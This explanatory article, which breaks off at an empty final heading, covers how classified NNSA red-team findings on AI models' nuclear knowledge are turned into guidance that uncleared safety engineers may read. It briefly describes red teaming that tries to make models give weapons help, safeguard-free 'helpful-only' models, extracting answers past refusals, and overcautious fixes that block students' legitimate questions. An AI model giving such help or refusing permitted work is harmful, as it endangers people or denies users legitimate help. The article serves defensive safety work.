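# Turning classified nuclear findings about AI models into fixes by uncleared developers

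## Why a classified nuclear finding cannot go straight to the engineers

Companies that develop large AI models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, check them for knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. This check is unusually hard for nuclear weapons because much of what an assessor would need to know is a state secret, and the people who know it mostly work for governments. In the United States, they work for or alongside the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons and for countering their spread.

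NNSA began red teaming Anthropic's Claude models in April 2024, with experts trying to make the models do what they should not. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, NNSA specialists started with Claude 3 Sonnet and later moved to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Anthropic believed no leading commercial model had been in a top secret environment before. Anthropic later described a full year of this red teaming.

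A finding is a test result showing that a model gave, or could give, dangerous nuclear or radiological help. The developer's safety team, which builds and maintains the model's protections, then has to fix the fault. But most of the team hold no security clearance, so they are not allowed to read about it.

### Who is involved, and what each can see

The Energy Department's national laboratories are government-owned research centres, some of which design nuclear weapons. Anthropic names the laboratories and NNSA as partners in its nuclear work but doesn't say which laboratories are involved. Within the company, three groups have different access.

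| Party | Part in the process | Access to a full finding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NNSA specialists | Run the tests and judge the answers | Yes, with the right clearance and a need to know |
| National laboratory staff | Supply weapons expertise | Yes, on the same terms |
| Developer's leaders | Decide on releases, staff and money | No, unless they personally qualify |
| Developer's cleared employees, if it has any | Can speak to both sides | Possibly, for the findings they need |
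| Developer's safety team | Builds the repair | No, only what the government has made shareable |

The last column is an inference from the access rules, because Anthropic's public account of the work does not cover who saw what. The company does say that NNSA had to keep certain information classified and that Anthropic had to protect its users' data. So the people who know which questions are dangerous cannot simply browse real conversations to see whether anyone is asking those questions.

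### The rules on nuclear information

Most classified information in the United States is National Security Information, which an official has decided, under an executive order, needs protection. Nuclear weapons information falls under a separate law, the Atomic Energy Act, and a separate category, Restricted Data. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Introduction* to the Energy Department's classification rules defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material (broadly, the material that can fuel a weapon or a reactor); and the use of that material to produce energy. The definition excludes data that the government has declassified or moved to another category.

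New information that fits this definition counts as Restricted Data from the start, until the director of the department's Office of Classification rules on it. People often call this "born secret". Under the U.S. Code's *Classification and declassification of Restricted Data*, the government declassifies such data once it determines that publication would not pose an undue risk to the country's defence and security.

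Not all nuclear information is classified. *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, directs the official to weigh whether the information would help an adversary or a terrorist towards a weapon, and whether it is so widely known among knowledgeable people that classifying it would make the classification system less credible. If significant doubt remains, the official may not classify the information. Detailed designs of nuclear explosives are presumed classified. Basic physics and most civilian power reactor technology are presumed unclassified, so a model that explains how a power station works would not normally be a problem.

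To read Restricted Data, a person needs one of two Energy Department clearances, Q or L, which the department calls access authorizations. Like other classified information, Restricted Data is classified as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret according to the damage that disclosure could do. Under the Department of Energy's *Personnel Security* (2022), an order that the department amended in 2024, a Q gives access to Restricted Data generally, while an L gives access only to the Confidential level. A Top Secret clearance from another agency does not confer either one, but it does shorten the wait. According to the Department of Energy's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, the department can grant a Q based on a recent Top Secret investigation, without starting a new one.

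Besides a clearance, the reader must have a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need-to-know, meaning that someone with authority over the information has determined that this person requires it for an official purpose. Under the order, nobody gets access solely because of their office, position or clearance. A chief executive therefore has no right to the information by virtue of the title, and a Q holder who works on one weapons question has no general right to read about the others. Some weapons data is further divided into compartments. An older page by FAS, the Federation of American Scientists, describes numbered "Sigma" categories, each open only to people approved for it.

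Could a developer simply get its whole safety team cleared? The department's rules make that difficult:

- Only US citizens aged 18 or over are eligible. Non-citizens can get limited access in rare cases, when they have urgently needed skills and no qualified citizen is available.
- The department may not process clearances to build up a pool of people who already hold them, or in anticipation of unspecified classified work.
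- The order covers the department's own employees, its contractors and subcontractors, consultants, and staff of other agencies. An engineer at a company with no such relationship would, it seems, need one first.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *General Provisions* on access to Restricted Data include a permit scheme for private parties, but it covers data applicable to civil uses. A finding about weapons would presumably fall outside it.

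Below all this is controlled unclassified information, which is not classified but is still subject to federal limits on handling and sharing. People can read it without a clearance but need a legitimate reason to pass it on. As an example of limits on unclassified material, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Management of Restricted Data (RD), Formerly Restricted Data (FRD)* requires agencies to restrict even the unclassified parts of the department's classification guides to people with a need to know. A safety engineer might therefore be allowed to read a summary of a finding but not to post it on the company's internal chat. In 2025, Anthropic built a filter from NNSA's list of nuclear risk indicators. The company has not published the marking on the material it received, and has said only that NNSA wrote the list at a level its team could receive.

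### Why owning the model does not help

Owning a model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how the model behaves) and being able to ask it anything do not give a developer a right to an NNSA assessment. The regulation defines information as facts, data or knowledge, as opposed to the medium that holds them. Classified matter includes any electronic file that contains or reveals classified information. The protection therefore applies to the fact, regardless of who owns the software. The assessment is also the government's own work, since NNSA staff did the testing and made the judgments.

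The Energy Department may also apply the Restricted Data classification to information that a private party generated without a government contract. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary may do this, in writing, and the department must then give notice in the *Federal Register*. This rule would seem to apply if a developer's engineers came across a dangerous answer on their own computers. It is less clear how the rules treat an answer that the same model gives to an NNSA specialist inside a classified system. The regulation's definitions don't mention machine-written text, so applying them takes interpretation. The distinction probably matters little to the safety team, because the document they want would combine the answer with the government's question and its opinion of the answer.

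### What a finding contains

A finding consists of the question, the model's answer, and an expert judgment of whether the answer is accurate and how useful it would be to someone building a weapon. Each part can be sensitive for a different reason.

A specialist who knows which problems hold up weapons programmes will ask about them, so a good question can reveal what those problems are, and a full set of questions reveals more. The Energy Department's rules provide for classification by association or compilation, in which items that look harmless individually become sensitive when combined.

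The model's answer may be classified even if the model learned everything in it from public text. An unauthorized disclosure does not automatically declassify Restricted Data, and according to the regulation, open literature may contain information that is still classified. Public text is a common source of training data. Anthropic, for instance, trained Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on public internet data, on data from contractors, third parties and users who had opted in, and on data it generated itself. A model might also combine scattered public facts into something that no single source contains. The Office of Classification would decide whether that combination is new information in the legal sense.

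The expert judgment is usually the most sensitive of the three. Under the department's "no comment" policy, people with access to Restricted Data must not confirm or expand on the classification status or technical accuracy of suspected Restricted Data in open literature. The stated reason is that commenting can do greater damage by confirming the information's location, classification, or accuracy. The rule concerns open literature, so applying the same reasoning to a model's answers is an inference, though a small one when the answer repeats something from the internet.

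In a hypothetical case, a model asked the same question ten times gives three different answers, and an engineer reading the transcript can't tell which is correct. If a weapons scientist marks the second answer correct, the transcript becomes verified weapons information. Marking the other two wrong would reveal nearly as much. The engineer could have got all three answers by asking the model, so the government has to protect the scientist's judgment of which is correct.

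Not every part of every finding is classified. A model's answer that only restates a textbook may well be unclassified, but someone with the authority to make that decision has to review it before it leaves the secure environment.

### From test to retest

A finding that leads to a repair passes through seven steps. Anthropic has publicly described versions of the testing, sharing and building steps. The others are reconstructed from the access rules.

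1. Test. Specialists question the model in a secure environment. They work without the developer's record of real users' conversations, so they have to guess how people would actually ask.
2. Judge. The specialists decide whether an answer is accurate and whether it would help. At this point the finding is complete, and only people with clearance and a need to know can read it.
3. Write a shareable version. Someone removes the classified content. The result is a sanitized summary, or some more general product such as a list of warning signs. Most of the loss happens here: the exact question, the exact answer and the reason it mattered are the likeliest things to go.
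4. Pass it on. NNSA, or a cleared employee of the developer, gives the shareable version to the safety team. More disappears if the team asks a follow-up question and the only true answer is classified.
5. Choose a fix. The team might retrain the model to refuse, filter conversations, or take material out of the training data. Nothing new drops out at this step, but the team has to choose with what is left.
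6. Build it. Engineers make the change and try it on examples of their own. These stand in for the classified questions and may not resemble them.
7. Retest. People allowed to see the original questions and answers repeat the classified test. The result is itself a finding, or the absence of one, so any explanation of why a repair failed has to go back through step 3.

The first danger in this process is the blind patch, a change to a model or its filters by people who do not know exactly what fault they are correcting. Such a patch can block too much or too little. Suppose, in another invented example, that the team learns from the summary only that the model was "too helpful on weapons design". They could make the model refuse anything close to the subject, including students' legitimate questions; Anthropic gives nuclear engineering coursework as an example of what an overcautious system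 might refuse. Or they could block only the phrasings they think of and miss the ones specialists use. The team would have trouble noticing the second error because nobody can show them the conversation that went wrong.

The second danger is that the developers cannot verify their own fix. The safety team can write a thousand test prompts, and the model can pass all of them, without showing that it would now handle the original question safely. Only someone allowed to read that question can ask it again. If the retest is late, the developer may also have moved on to a newer model. Anthropic unveiled Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, two months after NNSA had begun work on Claude 3 Sonnet.

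### How much of this is public

Outsiders can check very little of this because Anthropic did not disclose the findings of the NNSA pilot, citing their sensitivity. It told Axios that it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organizations. So the public has no example of a nuclear finding and the change it led to.

Related testing arrangements are not much more open. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to their new models. These did not provide for public transparency about the testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 lists chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and misalignment as the subjects of the tests under the company's scaling policy,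 which ties its safeguards to what its models can do. The summary does not list nuclear weapons, though someone may still have tested for them.

The question of what to tell a developer after a classified test also arises in cybersecurity. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 sets up a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and tells officials to share the assessments with developers "as appropriate" (Federal Register, 2026), so those officials decide how much a developer learns.

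## Writing a version of the finding that uncleared staff may read

In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety document published with the model in February 2026, Anthropic writes that after a test "NNSA shares only high-level metrics and guidance with Anthropic". The company relies on partners for nuclear and radiological testing and does none itself. It says NNSA's unpublished results inform safety measures that the two develop together. The November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 has the same wording.

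"High-level metrics" could mean a single pass mark or a table of scores by topic, and an engineer can do far more with the table. "Guidance" presumably includes NNSA's list of risk indicators.

The sentence may also be out of date. The card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic published on 1 September 2026, has no nuclear heading in its table of contents, and its weapons section covers only chemical and biological weapons. The names of the danger thresholds have changed too. Anthropic measured Opus 4.6 against "CBRN-4" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) and Mythos 5.1 against "CB-1" and "CB-2". NNSA may still be testing models and sharing the same kind of information as before. Anthropic also publishes separate risk reports that cover all its models at once, and a company can drop a subject from one document while the work continues.

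### How a finding becomes unclassified text

NNSA staff can't simply delete the most sensitive lines of a finding and email the rest. The Energy Department trains people called derivative classifiers to decide whether a document contains classified information, and it gives each of them authority over particular subjects. "Reviewer" is a clearer term here, because AI filters are also called classifiers.

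"Derivative" means that the reviewer compares each statement in the draft with a classification guide, a list of topics with the classification of each, rather than deciding from scratch what is secret. If no entry fits, the reviewer has to refer the question upwards, ultimately to the Office of Classification. That might happen often with AI models. A guide for people who write weapons reports could easily have an entry for a certain fact and none for "a commercial chatbot got this fact right six times out of ten". It isn't publicly known whether the department has written guidance for that case.

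Where a statement is classified, the author can remove it or make it more general. Here is an invented finding in four versions, with blanks for the sensitive parts:

1. Asked about [quantity] in [component], the model gave [value], which is correct.
2. Asked about a quantity in [component], the model gave a correct value.
3. The model gave a correct value in answer to a question about weapon design.
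4. The model's answers about weapon design need stronger protection.

Version 1 is the finding. Version 2 leaves out the number, but a safety engineer could get it by asking the model, and the sentence would then confirm it. Version 3 is much safer because weapon design is a large subject, but it still contains the word "correct", a judgment government experts avoid giving about suspected Restricted Data. Version 4 probably contains nothing classified, but it doesn't tell the engineer whether the trouble was a number, an explanation or a calculation.

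Writing a new summary is usually better than blacking out parts of the old document, because the position and length of a gap can reveal information. The old document also may not show which paragraphs are unclassified. Reports containing ordinary classified information normally have a marking on every paragraph, but documents containing Restricted Data don't need these markings, so someone may have to go through the whole text to find the unclassified parts.

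The reviewer then reads the draft as a whole, and somebody decides how the recipients must handle it. Unclassified text can still be subject to legal restrictions. One category, Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information, has its own access rules and covers certain sensitive material about nuclear facilities and their security, along with some declassified weapons information. The safety team needs the marking to know, for example, whether an engineer who isn't a US citizen may read the summary, or whether anyone may paste it into a prompt for an AI system that labels conversations.

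Text may be unfit to publish even if no law restricts it. The *AI-Nuclear Workstream* is a joint project of AI companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. It releases material publicly only after domain experts have reviewed it, on the grounds that publications about AI and nuclear threats can spread hazardous information or draw attention to it. A company with no cleared staff could apply the same caution to a summary it receives.

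### Why the fifth summary is harder to write than the first

The department has two rules for classifying combinations of unclassified information. Classification by association applies when two or more unclassified facts, combined in a particular way, produce a classified statement. Classification by compilation applies when the selection, arrangement or completeness of a large collection of similar unclassified items adds enough value to justify classifying the collection.

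The best-known dispute over this idea began in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article about how the hydrogen bomb works, by a journalist who said he had relied on unclassified sources. The government argued that public material could become dangerous once someone compiled it. A federal judge blocked publication, but the government dropped the case some months later, after similar material had appeared elsewhere. The courts therefore never fully settled how far the argument extends, but reviewers routinely apply the principle to the government's own documents.

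For a safety team the problem builds up over time. Suppose, again as an invention, that NNSA sends a developer three summaries in a year:

- In March it writes that a model's failures all concerned one stage of a weapons programme.
- In June, after the developer asks for more help, it writes that the worrying answers were numbers and not explanations.
- In October it writes that an older model failed in the same place and a smaller model did not.

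A reviewer could reasonably approve any one of these summaries. But an engineer who has all three can ask all three models about that stage, keep only the numerical answers, and look for values that the two failing models share and the smaller one gets differently. That list might be short, in which case NNSA would have nearly told the engineer which numbers are right, even though no summary contained a number.

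Developers are unusually well placed to do this. During testing, for example, Anthropic uses "helpful-only" versions of its models, with the safeguards and refusal training removed. An engineer with such a version could do it by accident while trying to reproduce the fault, whereas an ordinary reader of the March summary would first have to get past the model's refusals.

A reviewer of the October summary therefore needs to read the earlier two and know roughly what the safety team can do with its own models. Details that NNSA releases early may limit what it can release later, so it matters whether the first summary's details are useful. If NNSA tests several companies' models and the companies compare notes, they will together have more information than NNSA gave any one of them. An automated test that a developer can run repeatedly lets information accumulate faster.

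### What intelligence agencies do with tear-lines

Intelligence agencies have had a version of this problem for decades. An agency might learn from an informant that a group plans to attack a port. The port's security manager needs the warning but must not find out about the informant. So the agency writes two versions in one report, separated by a line. Only readers with the right clearance get the fuller version, while the other can go to a wider group. The shareable version is still called a tear-line because recipients of paper reports could tear the page at the line.

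Under a 2012 directive from the US Director of National Intelligence, a tear-line should keep the substance of the report and leave out the sources, methods and operational details. The 9/11 Commission had already urged that reports begin with the most shareable version that was still meaningful, so that as many people as possible could read at least part of them.

Report writers draft a tear-line along with the report, while they still remember which details matter. NNSA could do the same for model tests by giving every topic a plain, unclassified name before the test starts and writing the shareable result on the day the specialists judge the answers. A reviewer could then approve the topic names once. It isn't known whether NNSA works this way.

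The content of a tear-line transfers less well to nuclear findings. In the port example, the author can cut the secret source and lose little, because the substance is shareable. In a nuclear finding, the substance itself is often secret. The safety team already knows the source, which is its own model, and wants to know what the model got right. A tear-line also often moves information from a high classification to a lower one, for readers who have some clearance. Most safety engineers have none, so their version must be unclassified.

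The closer match is a warning that tells people what to do but not why. Governments, for instance, give companies lists of suspicious internet addresses and file signatures so the companies can block them without learning how an agency found them. A list of nuclear risk indicators works much the same way.

### Five forms a summary can take

NNSA can tell a safety team about a result in several ways. The table lists them in probable order of how much they reveal, from least to most. The order is a judgment based on the access rules, and a badly written list of indicators could easily reveal more than a careful set of prompts.

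| Form | What an engineer can do with it | What it may give away |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pass or fail | Hold back the model, or start work on it | Almost nothing the first time; over many models, roughly where the pass mark is |
| Overall score | Compare models, and see whether a change helped at all | How useful the model is to a weapons maker in general |
| Score by topic | Work on the weak subject and leave the others alone | Which subjects NNSA tests, and where the model's answers are good |
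| List of risk indicators | Build a filter and write test conversations | What the government regards as signs of weapons work, which could help someone avoid them |
| Unclassified example prompts | Try them on the model directly and train on them | How specialists ask, and perhaps the original question if an example is too close to it |

Anthropic publishes many of its biological results in detail, which gives some idea of what uncleared engineers are missing about nuclear findings. One test in the Anthropic card for Mythos 5.1 involves ten dangerous viruses and five scoring criteria. A pass-or-fail summary would record that the model did not reach the "low concern" level. A score would add that it met all five criteria for one virus out of ten. The card also reports that every model tested got full marks on two of the criteria and that results varied on the other three. From this, an engineer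 can tell which part of the task the model still fails, and so can anyone else who reads the card. Anthropic evidently thought that acceptable for this test, but the government might well refuse to release the nuclear equivalent.

An overall score can also hide disagreement among the raters. When experts rated the help that Mythos 5.1 gave with chemical weapons, two rated it equal to a knowledgeable specialist's, and a third gave it a zero. The average would match none of their ratings. According to the same card, reviewers also found errors of scale and learned that some of the model's figures were guesses. Learning which of a model's numbers are guesses is nearly as useful to a weapons designer as learning which are right, so a nuclear specialist probably couldn't include a similar remark in a summary for uncleared staff.

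A score is also hard to act on if the reader doesn't know what the questions stand for. Anthropic had this problem with biological weapons when it assessed Opus 4.5. It could not rule out as clearly as it wanted that the model would help a state's weapons programme, and said this was partly because "information access restrictions" limited its understanding of who the threat actors were and what they needed. The system card does not connect that remark to nuclear work, where the restrictions are presumably tighter.

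Example prompts look like the most useful form because an engineer can run them at once, but it would be hard to tell how a model's performance on unclassified nuclear prompts relates to danger. The Opus 4.5 card describes the same problem in biology. SecureBio, an organization that works on biological risks, wrote questions about unusual engineering of harmless organisms as a stand-in for questions about weapons, which would be hazardous to write down. Biologists with doctorates scored 14% on a subset of the questions, and the model scored about 52% on the test. Anthropic could not say what score would be worrying, because nobody knew how performance on the harmless questions translated into danger, so it treated the result as a weak signal.

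Topic scores and risk indicators seem the most useful relative to how much they reveal. Indicators describe what concerns the government rather than a fault in a particular model, so NNSA can have one list reviewed and give it to several developers. For the same reason, a developer can't learn from the list alone whether its own model has a problem. A topic score shows whether it does and which part of the list matters.

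### An invented test with 20 topics

Suppose the agreed limit is a 5% failure rate, and NNSA asks a model 200 questions, 10 on each of 20 topics. If the model gives dangerous help on 8 questions, its overall failure rate is 4%.

The 8 failures might all be in one topic, or there might be one in each of eight topics. These are different faults. Here is what each kind of summary would contain:

| What NNSA shares | All 8 failures in one topic | One failure in each of eight topics |
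| --- | --- | --- |
| Pass or fail | Pass | Pass |
| Overall failure rate | 4% | 4% |
| Number of topics with a failure | 1 | 8 |
| Highest failure rate in any topic | 80% | 10% |
| Rate by topic | 80% in one, 0% in nineteen | 10% in eight, 0% in twelve |

The first two lines are the same in both cases, but someone who wants help only with the weak topic will get it 8 times out of 10. The 4% figure describes only a user who asks about all twenty topics equally, and a person building a weapon has no reason to do that.

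The concentration is very unlikely to be bad luck. If 8 failures landed at random among the 200 questions, the chance of all 8 falling in the same topic would be 20 × C(10,8) / C(200,8), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of n. That comes to about one in 60 billion. Something specific is wrong, such as a subject that the refusal training never covered.

The scattered case is harder to interpret. With only 10 questions per topic, one failure is compatible (at the usual 95% confidence) with a true failure rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, so an engineer with the full table would be wrong to treat those eight topics as eight separate faults. A general weakness, where the model occasionally answers questions it should refuse, is at least as plausible. The repair would then be more refusal training on all topics, whereas the concentrated fault calls for work on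 one subject. A team that has seen only "4%" can't tell which repair it needs, and a team that has seen only "pass" might do nothing.

NNSA could avoid this without publishing its topic list by merging the 20 topics into 4 broad categories of 50 questions each. The concentrated fault would then appear as a 16% failure rate in one category and 0% in the other three. By chance alone, all 8 failures would land in the same category only about once in 26,000 tests, so the engineer could still tell that the fault is concentrated. The category names could be broad enough to reveal very little. The engineer would have a larger area to search and would probably block more legitimate questions while fixing the fault.

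An even simpler option is to share the third and fourth lines of the table without naming the topic. The developer would learn only that one topic has failures and that its failure rate is 80%. With those two numbers, the developer would know not to release the model on the strength of a 4% average, and to look for a narrow gap. The team would have to find the gap without being told the subject, or ask someone who is allowed to know it.

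## Using cleared employees as go-betweens

An employee of the developer who may lawfully read the full finding could act as a go-between for the safety team. The employee can't repeat what the sanitized summary leaves out, but can use some of it to tell the team whether they are working on the right problem.

No developer appears to have publicly confirmed using a cleared employee as a go-between for nuclear findings. The rules on getting access are public, but how the job would work day to day mostly has to be inferred from them.

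### Getting access to a finding

The employee needs a sponsor, a background investigation, an Energy Department clearance, a need to know the particular finding, and an approved place to read it.

An employee cannot apply for a clearance without a sponsor, however useful they would be as a go-between. Under the regulation reproduced in FindLaw's *Access to Restricted Data*, a person can qualify through work for the Energy Department or one of its contractors, through a need that the Defense Department or NASA certifies, or through an access permit.

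A private company can apply for an access permit itself, but permits are meant for civil uses and won't work here. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Permits for Access to Restricted Data* excludes Top Secret information and anything on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons. Permits do cover some data on uranium enrichment, which might be relevant if a finding concerned how to make the material for a weapon. But the applicant has to be a plausible participant in the enrichment business or have another qualifying use for the technology, and an AI developer presumably meets neither condition. Each reader would also still need a clearance. The official in charge can waive requirements, but it's hard to see why the department would stretch a civil scheme to cover weapons data when it could sign a contract.

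The developer probably needs a contract with the Energy Department or one of its laboratories. It isn't public whether Anthropic's partnership with NNSA is based on such a contract.

Employees must then wait for a background investigation. The most recent official figures are in the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees reform of government vetting. In the third quarter of fiscal 2026, investigations took 60 days for high-risk cases, which include Top Secret clearances, and 40 days for moderate-risk cases, which include Secret clearances. Both figures exclude the slowest tenth of cases. The backlog had grown from 98,000 investigations in January to more than 152,000.

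Those figures cover only the investigation. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which does most of the government's background investigations, has given an industry advisory committee figures for the whole process. ClearanceJobs, a news site on security clearances, reported them for contractors' employees:

| Stage | Top Secret | Secret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting the case | 20 days | 21 days |
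| Investigation | 97 days | 59 days |
| Decision | 126 days | 117 days |
| Total | 243 days | 197 days |

The totals for the first quarter of fiscal 2026 were 227 and 156 days, according to ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026), so the wait has lengthened. GAO, Congress's audit office, has found inaccuracies in the government's timeliness statistics, which also omit some of the time at the start of a case. The Energy Department reports its processing times separately, so these totals are only a rough guide to the wait for a Q clearance.

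As a rough guide, an Anthropic engineer who applied in late November 2025, when the company released Claude Opus 4.5, and waited 243 days would have received a clearance in late July 2026, more than five months after Opus 4.6 came out. A developer therefore needs a cleared go-between before there is a finding to read, but the department may not clear people just to have them available. A standing agreement to test each new model would presumably be a specific enough reason to clear someone.

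It may be quicker to hire someone who already holds a Q clearance, for instance from a national laboratory, but the new employer would still have to sponsor that person.

NNSA would also have to agree that the employee needs to know about the particular finding. It might reasonably decide that a go-between working on the model's refusals needs to know the topic and severity but doesn't need the full transcript.

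Finally, the employee needs a place to read the classified findings. The Code of Federal Regulations requires contractors that hold classified material to store it in approved containers, vaults or specially built areas. The company also needs a facility clearance, which involves a check for foreign ownership, control or influence. DCSA's target is to finish that vetting within 14 days of receiving a complete package in 90% of cases.

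A small developer could avoid paying for classified storage by sending its cleared employee to read findings at a government site. The employee's notes would stay there, so checking a detail later would mean another trip.

### What the go-between may do with it

An invented example makes the job easier to picture. The go-between reads a finding on Monday, and the safety team meets on Tuesday to plan its work. With NNSA's agreement, the go-between could probably do four things at that meeting:

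- Change the order of work, for example by asking the team to deal with nuclear refusals before a less urgent problem with chemistry.
- Pick among fixes that the team has already designed. If the engineers propose more refusal training, a new filter, or both, the go-between can say "both".
- Read an unclassified design and ask for a change, such as making the filter check the model's answers as well as users' questions.
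- Say "that's not enough" and send the team back to try again.

The go-between can't explain any of these choices if the explanation is classified. Each choice also draws on classified knowledge, even when it is put in ordinary words. It would be safest for a government classification reviewer to approve in advance the kinds of advice the go-between may give.

Cleared employees also may not write the classified detail into a ticket, the entry engineers use to track a piece of work. Ticket systems usually run on ordinary company networks. They send email notifications and make backups, and other software may index the text. One careless sentence could leave classified information in a dozen places, and people without clearances would have to help find it.

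Putting classified detail into training data would be worse. If the go-between wrote classified question-and-answer pairs to teach the model what to refuse, the model might learn the answers too, and someone who got past the refusals could extract them. A classifier trained on the same pairs would be less likely to recite them, but its developers would still have put classified text into an unclassified system and given copies to everyone who maintains it.

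An engineer might also paste one of the model's answers into a chat and ask, "Is this the kind of thing they found?" The go-between has to give the same reply every time, even when the pasted answer is harmless nonsense. If the go-between says "no, that's fine" nine times and "I can't discuss that" the tenth, the engineer can infer that the tenth answer resembles the classified finding. This rule will irritate the engineers, who will sometimes waste days on something the go-between knew was irrelevant.

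### When an instruction reveals the reason

The more useful an instruction is, the more likely it is to reveal what the go-between read. An instruction to "strengthen refusals on weapons design" reveals very little. If the instruction is "refuse questions about [component] when the user asks for [quantity]," the team can infer nearly everything except the number.

Suppose the safety team keeps its nuclear test prompts in 64 folders, one per subject, and the finding concerns folder 17. If the go-between says "work on folder 17", that reveals the secret subject. The go-between could instead name eight folders, folder 17 and seven decoys. The team would do about eight times as much work but wouldn't know which one the finding concerned.

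Hiding the real folder among random decoys works once. If a later finding also concerns folder 17, and the go-between names it with seven decoys newly chosen at random, an engineer who compares the two lists will find folder 17 on both, usually with one other folder or none. Each of the old decoys has a 7 in 63 chance of being on the new list, so on average fewer than one of the seven will be. The go-between should therefore reuse the same seven decoys and keep a record of them in classified storage, because the record shows which folder is real.

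Go-betweens can also leak classified information by accident through their own work. Someone who knows which question the model answered badly will find it hard to write 50 innocent-looking test prompts without drifting towards that question, so it seems better for go-betweens to review prompts that others wrote than to write them.

### Problems with relying on one person

The uncleared team can't check the go-between's advice. If the go-between rejects three filter designs in a row, the designs may all be bad, or the go-between may have misunderstood the finding, or may know a lot about nuclear weapons but little about filters. An engineer would normally settle this by asking for the failing example. Because the example is classified, the engineer can only trust the go-between or complain to a manager, who can't see it either.

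Conflicting incentives make the go-between's job harder. The employer pays the go-between's salary, may have granted shares, and wants to release the model. The government controls the clearance, which the job requires. One go-between might accept a weak fix to avoid delaying a launch, while another might reject every fix to protect their clearance. Both would tell the team that they can't discuss the decision, so the team would have little way to tell whether these incentives had influenced it.

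NNSA can reduce the problem by asking to hear the go-between's advice and correcting it in a secure room. A retest would also expose a weak fix eventually, but it would be less likely to expose an unnecessary one, because a model still passes if its filter blocks twice as much as it needs to.

Work also queues up behind a single go-between, who has to read every finding, attend every meeting where it matters and review every design, and who will sometimes be on holiday. If several fixes are under way before a release, the engineers will start guessing what the go-between would say, and their fixes will be blind patches again.

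When a go-between resigns, the damage lasts longer. They can't leave a handover document on the company's network, and a successor needs a clearance and permission to see the old records. The safety team is left with a list of decisions without reasons, such as "never relax this filter". If someone wants to relax the filter two years later because it blocks physics students, nobody on the team will know whether the original fault still exists in the current model.

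### What companies have disclosed

OpenAI has said the most about cleared staff, but in connection with other work. *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) announced a plan to put an OpenAI reasoning model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for researchers from three national laboratories. For the laboratories' nuclear security work, OpenAI promised "careful and selective review of use cases" and advice on AI safety from its researchers with clearances. These researchers help decide how the government uses a model, but OpenAI did not say that they carry test findings back to the people who fix its public products.

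The second announcement, OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), covers the use of its models on classified defense systems. It describes cleared engineers helping the government "with cleared safety and alignment researchers in the loop". OpenAI also says it will run and update classifiers in that deployment, and that its safety researchers will help improve the systems over time. This is closer to the go-between's job, since people who can see classified use may influence a safeguard. But the announcement is still about military use of a model, and it doesn't mention nuclear test results.

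Anthropic's public account of its nuclear work, *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, doesn't mention a cleared intermediary, but it doesn't rule one out. The company's Policy and Safeguards teams could have built the filter from NNSA's shareable list without any cleared employee.

The clearest public link between clearances at an AI developer and testing for national security risks is a job advertisement from about the end of 2024, Anthropic's *Facility Security Officer (FSO)*. The officer would run the company's government security program and support its testing with government agencies for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and other national security risks.

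A later job notice, Anthropic's *Research Engineer/Scientist, CBRN (Rad/Nuke)*, comes close to describing a go-between. The company wanted a nuclear specialist to build classifiers, work with national laboratory researchers and contribute to risk assessments that inform model releases. The qualifications included experience "translating complex technical nuclear findings into strategic recommendations" and the ability to work with classified information. It isn't public whether Anthropic filled the post or, if it did, whether the person hired holds a Q clearance.

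Anthropic had cleared employees by about August 2026. It advertised for a *Personnel Security Management Specialist* to manage their clearances on defense and intelligence contracts, and described the role as the second hire on its industrial security team since the program began. The advertisement does not mention the Energy Department. Some of those employees may have Energy Department access, but defense contracts alone wouldn't provide it.

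The people who review suspicious conversations may well have no clearance. In its job posting *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Radiological & Nuclear Harms* (2026), Anthropic sought someone to read real model interactions and quickly decide whether each was benign research or a credible attempt at harm. The listed requirements included a relevant degree or experience but no clearance.

Google doesn't appear to have said publicly whether any of its AI safety staff can read nuclear findings, and neither do Meta or xAI.

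### How many people to clear

The bottleneck and the departures are both reasons to clear more people. Suppose a go-between stays two years on average and takes eight months to replace, roughly the Top Secret wait above. A developer with one such post would have it vacant 25% of the time. If people leave independently of each other, two posts would both be vacant about 6% of the time, and three would all be vacant less than 2% of the time. Departures might not be independent, though, since a dispute with the government or a rival's hiring spree could remove all three people at once.

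With a second cleared employee, the go-betweens can also check each other's advice by debating a design in a secure room before giving the team one answer. This only works if NNSA gives both of them access to the same finding.

The benefit of clearing more employees shrinks quickly after the first few. Even a hundred cleared engineers could not put a classified answer into training data, because the public model and its filters would still be unclassified. They could discuss the fault freely among themselves and would probably design a better fix, but someone would still have to remove the secret from it before it left the secure environment. Each additional cleared employee might also let something slip in an ordinary meeting or be approached by a foreign intelligence service.

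Clearing most of the team would also exclude most non-citizens, who can rarely get access to Restricted Data. Developers such as Anthropic sponsor visas for safety jobs. If a developer moved its best safety work into a cleared group, some of its engineers could no longer do that work, perhaps including those who understand the model best.

Three or four go-betweens seems about right for a large developer, with at least two reading each finding. They should review the fixes that their uncleared colleagues build. A small company might have only one go-between, or borrow a cleared assessor from outside.

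## Building a filter from a shareable list of risk indicators

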